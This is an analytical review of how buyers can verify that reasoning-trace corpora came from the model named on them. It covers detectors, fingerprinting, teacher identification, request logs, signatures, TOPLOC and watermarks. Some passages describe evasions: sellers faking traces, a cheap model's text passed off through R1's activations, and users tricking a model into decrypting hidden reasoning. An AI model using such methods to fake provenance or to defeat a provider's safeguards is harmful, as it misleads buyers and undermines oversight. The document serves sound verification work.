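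Trained detectors have since overtaken these methods. They are neural networks that learn to separate human from machine-written text by training on many examples of both. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial trained detector, was the only tool in their comparison that kept false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram first among seven detectors, with Binoculars and a faster successor to DetectGPT in the bottom three.

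The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain prompt. When the models imitated a particular author from five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing.

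The error rate also depends on how a tester interprets the verdicts. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero rarely flagged essays from before the release of ChatGPT, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. Two good detectors can also disagree about text of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human.

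Even a perfect detector of this kind would be little help with a distillation corpus. A model wrote every trace, so the detector would flag R1's traces and a substitute's alike. To check the label, a tester has to identify which model wrote the traces. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, compared Binoculars scores with classifiers trained to name the model family, using texts from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Binoculars scores identified the right family for 45.6% of texts, against 20% for guessing. Several of the trained classifiers exceeded 99% on the same texts.

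A single predictability score does poorly at telling models apart because two models can write equally predictable text in different ways. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of machine-written books, instead uses an independent language model to rank each token from most to least expected, then records how often a token of one rank follows a token of another. The resulting grids differ between GPT and Gemini models but are similar for books by the same model, even in unfamiliar genres.

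### Naming the model that wrote a text

The best-known evidence that models have recognisable styles comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave the same chat prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They took an existing language model that turns texts into lists of numbers and trained it on 10,000 answers per model to predict which model wrote each one. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, where guessing would average 20%.

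To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the answers in various ways and repeated the experiment:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled instead of words | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
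| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice matters most, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about six percentage points. A much simpler classifier, using only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5%. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

The results for paraphrase and translation are of limited use to a buyer because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each row of the table, on text altered in the same way as the test text. The results show that paraphrased text still contains information about the model that wrote the original, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary R1 traces would recognise paraphrased ones. A buyer who doesn't know how a seller reworded the traces cannot prepare matching training data.

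A model's style changes little with sampling temperature, which can greatly affect the strength of a watermark. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart one model's answers at five temperatures, it was right only 37.9% of the time.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found weaker fingerprints when they tested newer models with much less training text. They used 799 prompts and one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Their classifier correctly identified the source of 81.4% of the original answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 55.9% after they used a model to paraphrase the answers and then removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation.

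The kind of task made an even larger difference. On prompts from a source that the classifier had not seen in training, it identified 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, 88% of creative texts and 85% of explanations, but only 36% of rewrites of a given text and 39% of texts that combined several sources. These last two tasks fix most of the content in advance and leave the model few choices. Fingerprints, like watermarks, work less well when the model has few choices. A mathematics problem also fixes much of the content of its solution.

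Classifiers also become less accurate when a model is updated. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each family and tested them on the three newer ones. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and to 65.3% when the subject matter also changed. Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, adapts a language model separately to each family's writing and checks which adaptation makes each token of a new text most likely. It caps the influence of any one token so that a few odd words can't decide the result. ATLAS did better, with 84.3% accuracy on new versions, but when the subject matter also changed its accuracy was 74.3%, which means it assigned about one text in four to the wrong family.

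### Telling reasoning traces apart

Chat answers and reasoning traces are different kinds of text, and Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, tested traces directly. They collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and code. Their method, LOT, compares two models at a time:

1. A language model reads a pair of traces for the same problem and describes how the reasoning differs.
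2. It marks where those features occur in other traces.
3. A simple classifier learns which features point to which model.
4. When the classifier makes a mistake, the language model reads the misclassified pair and proposes new features.

The result is a list of habits that a person can read and check. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, a model trained to reason about code, wrote a Python function in 20% of its solutions to ordinary mathematics problems, while Qwen3-8B did something similar in 2%. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format. Small Qwen3 models often reasoned in circles, evaluating the same information again.

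LOT identified the correct model for 80–100% of traces when the two models differed substantially in size, specialism or base model, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for models built on the same base, such as QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and it fell as the models became closer in size. In the size comparisons, the smaller Qwen3 models had been distilled from the largest one, so LOT was separating a teacher's traces from its students'. The same distinction matters for a corpus labelled "R1", because a seller could save money by generating it with one of R1's smaller students. LOT distinguished the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student from its teacher with 80–93% accuracy, but a dishonest seller would be more likely to use a larger student, which would be harder to detect.

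A classifier that is 80% accurate provides weak evidence about a single trace but could provide strong evidence about a whole corpus. If one model wrote 101 traces and the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of it assigning most of them to the wrong model would be less than one in a billion. In practice the errors are not independent, because a model tends to write in similar ways about similar problems. The calculation also assumes that one of the two models being compared wrote all the traces.

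### Recognising a teacher through its student

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up recognisable patterns as well as skills. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier then told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

Identifying the teacher is harder than detecting a difference. Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, on text from five teachers: two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. They expected each teacher to assign unusually high probability to its own student's text, but this test did not reliably identify the teacher. Comparing the student's wording with each teacher's did little better than chance.

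Sentence structure gave a better signal. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech, so that "the final answer is" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a classifier on the teachers' text to predict the teacher from the 50 most common sequences of four labels. On the students' text, the classifier named the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

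The advantage of grammar over wording is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. A classifier trained on sequences of up to four words averaged 54% over the seven tasks, compared with 60% for one trained on parts of speech, and the word-based classifier was slightly ahead on general instructions, though directly comparing student and teacher text failed. The paper gives the accuracy on summaries of medical articles as 68% in the text and 71% in a table, but grammar has a modest lead with either figure.

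More recent results are better. Ko and colleagues report that ATLAS identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tried, including students that shared a teacher but had different base models. ATLAS works from the student's output, so the tester does not need the student's weights.

Liu and colleagues traced the teacher's influence sentence by sentence. They had a distilled model solve new problems, then fed its solutions to the distilled model, its teacher and the student as it was before distillation. For each sentence of $n$ tokens, they computed the geometric mean of the token probabilities under each model:

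$$p = \exp\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k\right)$$

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, give a sentence probability of about 0.75. Let $p^T$, $p^S$ and $p^D$ be the results for the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. The method sorts the sentence with two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

| Condition, checked in this order | Label |
|---|---|
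| All three probabilities within $\alpha$ of one another | Shared |
| $p^T - p^S > \beta$ | From the teacher |
| $p^S - p^T > \beta$ | From the student |
| Otherwise | Boosted by distillation |

Liu and colleagues applied this to two of DeepSeek's distilled models and to LIMO-v2, a model with several teachers. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of a solution, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. On average, more than 70% of sentences were either from the teacher or boosted.

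This is good evidence that a student's habits carry over to new problems. It is less suitable as a test of origin, because the tester has to start with both the teacher and the original student. The label "from the teacher" means only that the teacher assigns the sentence a much higher probability than the original student does. Another reasoning model might assign it an equally high probability.

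### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues' method is the most thoroughly tested way to identify a teacher without a key. It scores each candidate by how much better the suspect predicts that candidate's answers than an earlier checkpoint did:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\ell_R\bigl(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\bigr) - \ell_S\bigl(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $y_i^{(k)}$ is candidate $k$'s answer to problem $x_i$, $S$ is the suspect, and $R$ is the earlier checkpoint, called the reference. The loss $\ell$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over the answer's tokens, so a lower loss means the model predicts the answer better.

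Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.10 on R1's traces and 0.50 on Llama's answers, while the suspect has 0.80 and 0.45. The suspect has a lower loss on Llama's answers because they are easier to predict. But its score, the reference's loss minus its own, is 0.30 for R1 and 0.05 for Llama, so the method selects R1. A score of 0.30 means the suspect gives R1's tokens about 35% more probability on average (geometric mean) than the reference does.

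In controlled experiments, the researchers trained four small models on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They did this with two sets of problems, which produced 24 students, and kept the 19 that improved on their base models. The candidate teachers also included Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 using problems that were not in the training data, even when the training problems were about mathematics and the test problems were about programming.

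The signal also appeared very early. For one student, the true teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples, and this held for each of the three teachers. A buyer could in principle test a corpus this way by training a small model on some of the traces and checking which candidate teacher's answers it predicts better than it did before training. The model before training would be the ideal reference, which is often missing when the suspect model belongs to someone else.

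Unusual instructions to the teacher made the task harder. When Llama wrote its answers under a highly customised prompt that the tester did not know about, the method identified it as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate a few of the student's own answers as examples raised the number to three.

#### The seven real students of R1

The researchers next tested seven public models trained on R1's output, six from DeepSeek itself and one, s1.1-32B, developed independently. Among ten candidate sources, including Claude Opus 4.6, o1 and o3, R1 ranked first for all seven models on both sets of test problems, although the tester did not know which problems or settings the developers had used.

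The method failed for all seven when the researchers gave it only R1's final answers and hid the reasoning. On one set of problems, R1's answers averaged 225 words without the reasoning and about 3,600 with it, so most of the text the students had learned to imitate was missing. The other candidates' output stayed the same, which probably explains why the result was worse than guessing. This seriously limits the method for closed teachers, whose operators often show users only a summary of the reasoning.

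#### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Ranking the candidates always produces a winner, even if the suspect learned from none of them. To detect distillation, Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin, which is the winner's score minus the runner-up's. The margin has to be significantly above a threshold on both sets of problems. They tested how well such thresholds carry over to new cases by running the method both with the true teacher on the list and with it removed:

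| Cases used to set the threshold | Teacher detected | Wrong model accused when the teacher was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled students, including others of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Controlled students of other teachers only | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Six of R1's real students, to test the seventh | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Five false accusations in 19 is too many for a dispute between companies. Margins depend heavily on the teacher, so a threshold that suits one teacher can be wrong for another. All six missed students in the controlled experiments had learned from Llama, the only one of the three teachers that wrote no reasoning traces. A single threshold chosen on the controlled students was right in 85.5% of the controlled cases but in only 53.6% of the cases with real models, which is barely better than chance.

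### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three disputed cases, in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

The most persuasive result concerns Alibaba's QwQ-32B. R1 came out in January 2025, between QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, so QwQ-32B could have been trained on R1's output. With the preview version, a close relative of QwQ-32B, as the reference, R1 ranked first on both sets of problems by a wide margin. However, a model that had learned from any source to reason at greater length might also have become better at predicting R1's long traces.

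For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model without R1's training in reasoning. This is a problem because accuracy can depend heavily on the reference. In the researchers' own experiments with an instruction-tuned Llama student and GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when they replaced an instruction-tuned reference with a base model, which has had no instruction tuning.

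The case against R1 also includes a test based on unusual characters, which o1 and o3 use more often than other models. The test uses two versions of o1's answers, one with the original characters and one with each unusual character replaced by a plain-text code. If a suspect learned from o1, its improvement over the reference should be smaller on the coded version. The reduction was 0.057–0.073 for four students the researchers trained on o1's output, and at most 0.037 for nine models that presumably had not learned from it.

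For R1 the reduction was 0.94, more than ten times the largest value for a known student of o1. The figure probably also measures something else, such as the distance between R1 and its old reference, so this large value is weaker evidence of distillation than it appears. The results for GPT-OSS-120B support this reading, since its figure was 0.32 with one reference and 0.83 with another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

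GPT-OSS had no suitable earlier checkpoint, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. o1 ranked low, but the researchers point out that this does not rule o1 out, because its hidden reasoning puts it at a disadvantage. They regard the conclusion for GPT-OSS as highly uncertain and all three cases as preliminary.

They also state that they tested the method only on students that learn from a single teacher in the last stage of training. Many corpora combine several teachers. It is also unknown how the method behaves when one model writes the traces and another rewrites them before training, as happened with the reconstructed "Opus" reasoning that barozp found.

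### Closed lists and converging styles

The main objection to fingerprints is that the tester has to guess the possible authors in advance. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on all but one of their models, then gave it the missing model's answers. When they left out Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT. A tester who didn't know about Grok would have found this result convincing. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limitation, as do Wadhwa and colleagues.

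Distillation makes the problem worse because it makes models' styles more similar. Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. If many developers train on R1's traces, more models will write like R1, and a trace in R1's style will be weaker evidence that R1 wrote it.

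Error rates are also less certain than with a secret key, because the tester has to measure false alarms on other models, and the result applies only to models similar to the ones tested.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, propose a more systematic way to make that measurement. The tester trains two groups of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers. The two groups' scores show what to expect from a suspect that learned from the teacher and from one that did not, and the tester uses them to convert the suspect's score into a p-value. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the suspect, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. However, the models in the second group had learned from no reasoning traces at all. A more realistic suspect would have learned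 from a different teacher's traces, which would make it harder to distinguish from a model that learned from this teacher.

Defenders of fingerprints have a better reply when a corpus is labelled with the name of its teacher, because the buyer can test that claim without listing every alternative. If the teacher is available and shows its reasoning, as R1 does, the buyer can have it solve the same problems again and compare the new traces with the ones for sale. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used tests of this kind in 2025 to check whether two sets of outputs came from the same model.

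The buyer can get a p-value by shuffling. They score how much the two sets of traces differ, then pick some of the problems at random, swap those problems' traces between the sets and compute the score again. After 999 repetitions, the rank of the original score among the shuffled ones gives the p-value, just as the real key's rank among 999 decoys did for Chang and colleagues.

This calculation needs no assumption about how other models write. If the same model produced both sets in the same way, and each set has one trace per problem, swapping the two traces for a problem makes no systematic difference.

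A low p-value shows that the sets differ, but not why. The seller may have used another model, used the right model with a different prompt or temperature, or filtered the traces. If the seller has disclosed the filter, the buyer can apply it to the new traces. With hundreds of thousands of traces, even a trivial difference in settings could produce a very small p-value, so the buyer also has to judge whether the difference is large enough to suggest another model. A high p-value is also ambiguous, because a close imitation of R1 could pass if the score measures the wrong features or the sample is small.

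## The case for records kept outside the text

Two models can write identical solutions to a short problem, and then no test on the text can show which one wrote a given copy. Defenders of records therefore rely on evidence made when the model wrote the text, which stays true even if others later copy, trim or imitate the words. This evidence can be a provider's request log, a signed receipt for each output, or a commitment to the model's internal calculations, which others can check by repeating them.

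### Request logs and the accusations of 2026

A company that sells access to a model logs which account sent each request, from which internet address and when. It keeps these logs for billing and security, so using them as evidence requires little beyond the investigators' time. AI companies have used them mainly to find out who is distilling their models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single request usually looked harmless, so the investigators looked for patterns across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests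 at coordinated times.

To link the accounts to companies, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It reports that the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

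Some of the DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A log would correctly record Claude as the author of this reasoning, but Claude would have written it after the answer, not while solving the problem.

OpenAI described a different technique in September. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, but users in this campaign copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and left open whether the rest was related.

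The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the source models and targeted skills for each company.

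The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This cannot be right as written, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's first release in January. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions.

#### What the accusers published and how the accused replied

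Anthropic published counts, a description of its methods and an approximate example of a prompt, but no log entries that an outsider could check. OpenAI published less. Johnson points out that its September post gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to provide any "for security reasons".

The sharpest public argument was over Moonshot's model Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim. China also rejected the allegation, insisting that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*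 (2026).

Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to a new architecture. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied to Kratsios with a timeline. By Xia's dates, Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days.

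Xia's argument is good against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's output. It is weaker against the idea that Moonshot used that output in a late round of fine-tuning, since Hugging Face needed only a few days to generate 800,000 traces with R1. The September advisory repeated the accusation, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3.

Even complete logs would not settle this dispute, because they record who received Claude's text but not whether the recipient trained a model on it. To establish that, an investigator would need the recipient's training records or a test on the trained model. Rawat and colleagues point out that outsiders can't apply the providers' methods, because these depend on private usage logs.

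A provider that keeps its outputs could do more for the buyer of a corpus by searching its archive for a disputed trace and confirming that its model wrote it. The buyer would have to trust the search, and the provider would have to store its customers' conversations. Logs can't help with an open-weight model run privately. For example, the advisory lists GPT-OSS-20B among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI would have no record of a copy running on Moonshot's own computers.

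### Signed records

A provider could give customers evidence that they can pass on, by signing each output as it leaves the model. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The provider puts the model's name $m$, the prompt $x$ and the output $y$ together in a fixed format.
2. A hash function $H$ turns this record into a short string of fixed length, called a digest.
3. The provider signs the digest with a private key that nobody else has, and sends the signature along with the output.
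4. Anyone who later receives the record recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

In symbols, the signature is

$$s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\bigl(H(m, x, y)\bigr)$$

Changing one character gives a completely different digest. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The signature is valid only for the original digest, so the check fails after any edit. No known method can find a second text with the same digest.

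A valid signature shows anyone with the public key that the provider vouched for this record. The check doesn't require access to the model, and its result is definite even for a trace of ten forced tokens, where a watermark would have no signal. Signatures also need little storage. A signature in Ed25519, a common format, takes 64 bytes, so signatures for a corpus of 220,000 traces would take about 14 megabytes.

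The larger burden falls on whoever edits the corpus. Developers often remove prompts, change the layout of formulas or cut repeated passages, and after any of these changes the text no longer matches the signed original. A seller can work around this by supplying the original with the edited trace, so the buyer can check the signature and compare the two versions.

A signature also doesn't prove that the model composed the text. Anyone can ask a model to repeat a text word for word, so a poisoned trace could carry a valid signature from the named teacher. The signed prompt would reveal this, so a buyer should insist on seeing it. Sellers may object, because good prompts are part of what they sell. A reseller could also sign with its own key, which would prove only that the reseller made the claim about the text's origin.

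Closed models add another problem, because the provider may show and sign only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the full traces hidden. In an experiment from its November 2026 report, described in 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), student models trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries and final answers.

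#### Signatures on files

When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic already attaches a signed note to the file's metadata. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that Anthropic says camera manufacturers also use to record where an image came from. For text, however, Anthropic's marking policy relies on a watermark, and the text schemes announced by Google, OpenAI and Mistral are also watermarks.

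A C2PA credential of this kind would give a corpus buyer only part of the information they need. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, it shows that Claude may have made or processed the file, but not who authored the content. The credential is also separate from the visible content, so a passage copied out of a signed file doesn't carry it. Anthropic's public checker doesn't examine text, but the company has a watermark detection service for text in private preview for eligible organisations.

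### Checking by recomputation

Signatures require trust in whoever holds the key. With an open-weight model, a buyer can instead repeat part of the model's calculation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, developed mainly at the AI company Prime Intellect. The method uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. Different models produce very different activations for the same text.

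An ordinary hash of the activations wouldn't work, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference would change the whole hash. Large activations are less sensitive to these rounding differences. When Ong and colleagues compared two ways of running the same model, the order of magnitude matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

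TOPLOC therefore keeps only the large values:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the generator takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, with their positions in the list.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial and stores the coefficients as a commitment.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished text through the same weights and finds the 128 largest activations again.
4. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with the recomputed values.

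The polynomial saves space. Two points determine a straight line, so the line's two coefficients can replace two positions and two values. Similarly, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and the full commitment takes 258 bytes. The calculation uses whole-number remainders to avoid rounding errors.

In the comparison, TOPLOC splits each number into an exponent, which gives its order of magnitude, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match. The results for exponents were far apart:

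| Difference between generation and check | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, with different processors or software | At most 28 |
| Same model, with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

There were no false alarms or misses, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same results, and their hardware tests used 400 prompts, too few to establish an error rate of one in 100,000. The wide gaps are more convincing than the lack of errors. The responses in those tests were only 512 tokens long, and numerical differences grew moderately with length, so reasoning traces, which can run to 16,000 tokens, would need a separate test.

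#### The cost of a check

A commitment takes about eight bytes per token, roughly twice the size of the English text itself but about a thousandth the size of the full activations. With Llama 2 13B, making the commitment added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds. Fully cryptographic proofs are far slower. One such method, zkLLM, took 986 seconds per proof for the same model, or about 23 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

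The verifier can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than writing them one by one, but still needs enough hardware to run the model. A spot check reduces the work. If a share $f$ of the traces is fake and the verifier checks $n$ at random, the chance of missing every fake is about

$$(1-f)^n$$

With 1% fakes and 300 checks, that chance is about 5%.

This suits a project that collects traces from contributors it doesn't know.

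#### A valid commitment for somebody else's text

TOPLOC has a serious gap as evidence of authorship, because its commitment shows that the named model processed the text but not that it chose the words. A dishonest contributor could pass the check by having a small, cheap model write a trace, running the trace through R1 once and submitting R1's activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a solution would have to examine how the generator sampled its tokens.

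A verifier can partly close the gap, because the run that produces the activations also gives R1's probability for every token. If R1 assigns very low probabilities to many of the tokens, it probably didn't generate them. This check is in effect a fingerprint test and has the same weakness against close imitations. A trace from a model distilled from R1 could still pass, as could a genuine R1 trace with a few altered steps.

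Small changes to the model or prompt are also hard to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and they expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be difficult to detect too.

### Cooperation and existing corpora

Signatures and commitments are useful for tracing a text's origin only if the generator creates them when it produces the text, and most existing corpora have neither. Hugging Face could sign OpenR1-Math-220k today, which would let buyers detect later changes to the file, but the signature would add no evidence that R1 wrote the traces beyond Hugging Face's existing claim. A TOPLOC commitment made now wouldn't add any either, since anyone can run R1 over old text.

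Defenders of records reply that watermarks have the same limits. The operator has to turn a watermark on before the model writes, and nobody can add one to a finished trace without rewording it. A dishonest generator can leave out both records and watermarks, and only fingerprints work without the generator's help.

This reply is fair about generation but doesn't cover what happens afterwards. A watermark stays in the text when someone copies it into another dataset and tolerates some editing, but a signature is lost as soon as one seller drops the column that holds it. Buyers could refuse unsigned traces, though at present they would have to refuse nearly everything on offer. Records of this kind also leave no signal in a student model, so they can't replace radioactivity when the training data is private.

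## Whether reasoning traces carry enough signal after curation

Unlike a signature, a watermark travels with the text, but it helps a buyer only if enough of it remains when the trace arrives. Too little may remain, because mathematics and code leave a model little choice of tokens, so each one carries little signal, and because developers filter, cut and rewrite the traces before anyone tests them. Defenders of watermarks reply that a trace often runs to thousands of tokens and that a test combines the evidence from all of them.

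### How long a trace has to be

The Gumbel-max bound shows how length makes up for low entropy. With an average entropy of $h$ per token, the number of tokens $T$ at which the average marked text scores $z$ standard deviations above chance is at most about

$$T \approx \left(\frac{z}{0.645\,h}\right)^2$$

A p-value of one in a million corresponds to a $z$ of 4.75. Reaching it takes roughly 600 tokens at an entropy of 0.3 nats per token (the nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) and 5,400 tokens at 0.1 nats. Using the exact Gamma distribution raises these figures slightly, to about 680 and 5,650. If the bound is tight, the average score at these lengths only just reaches the threshold, so about half of the marked texts would fall short.

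Real traces seem to lie between these two cases. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that a fifth of Qwen3-8B's tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats, so the average was at least 0.13 nats. At an average of 0.13 nats, the formula gives about 3,000 tokens, and it would give more at the lower temperatures that DeepSeek recommends.

Reinforcement learning probably lowers the entropy too. Sander and colleagues assume this but don't measure it, and they leave open how large the effect is across model families. The teacher in their experiment had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces, so their results don't settle how much signal a model trained directly with reinforcement learning would leave.

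The formula can overestimate the length needed because it treats all tokens alike. If the average is 0.1 nats but a fifth of the tokens hold all the entropy, a tester who scored only those tokens would keep the whole signal and discard four-fifths of the noise. The length needed would then drop from 5,400 tokens to about 1,100. TextSeal uses a conservative version of this idea, weighting tokens by entropy.

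### What marked traces scored

The most direct evidence comes from the teacher's traces in the TextSeal experiment, which were solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Sander and colleagues tested each trace separately:

| Watermark | Average $-\log_{10} p$ per trace | Median | Average length of usable traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 14.4 | 12.1 | 3,300–3,500 tokens |
| Gumbel-max | 14.9 | 9.1 | 2,400 tokens |
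| TextSeal, with entropy weights | 33.2 | 27.5 | 3,300–3,500 tokens |
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 3,300–3,500 tokens |

The median describes a typical trace better than the average, which a few very long traces can pull up. Even the lowest median, 9.1, corresponds to a p-value below one in a billion. A tester who screened 220,000 traces individually and wanted at most a 1% chance of any false alarm would need a p-value below about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and more than half of the traces under each watermark would meet that threshold. TextSeal's lead comes at least partly from its entropy weights, which the other two schemes did not use.

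For unmarked traces, whose p-values should be spread evenly, the average by chance is

$$\int_0^1 -\log_{10} p \; dp = \frac{1}{\ln 10} \approx 0.43$$

and the median is $\log_{10} 2$, or 0.30. The observed values of 0.39 and 0.25 are slightly lower. With 2,400 usable traces the gap is too large to be luck, but it is on the safe side, since it means that the p-values were a little too high. An average says little about the extreme tail, so this check doesn't confirm a false positive rate of one in a million on reasoning traces.

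The results also allow a rough estimate of the entropy. A Gumbel-max score with a p-value of $10^{-9.1}$ over 2,400 tokens implies, by the bound, an entropy of at most about 0.2 nats per token. A trace with that entropy needs about 1,400 tokens to reach a p-value of one in a million.

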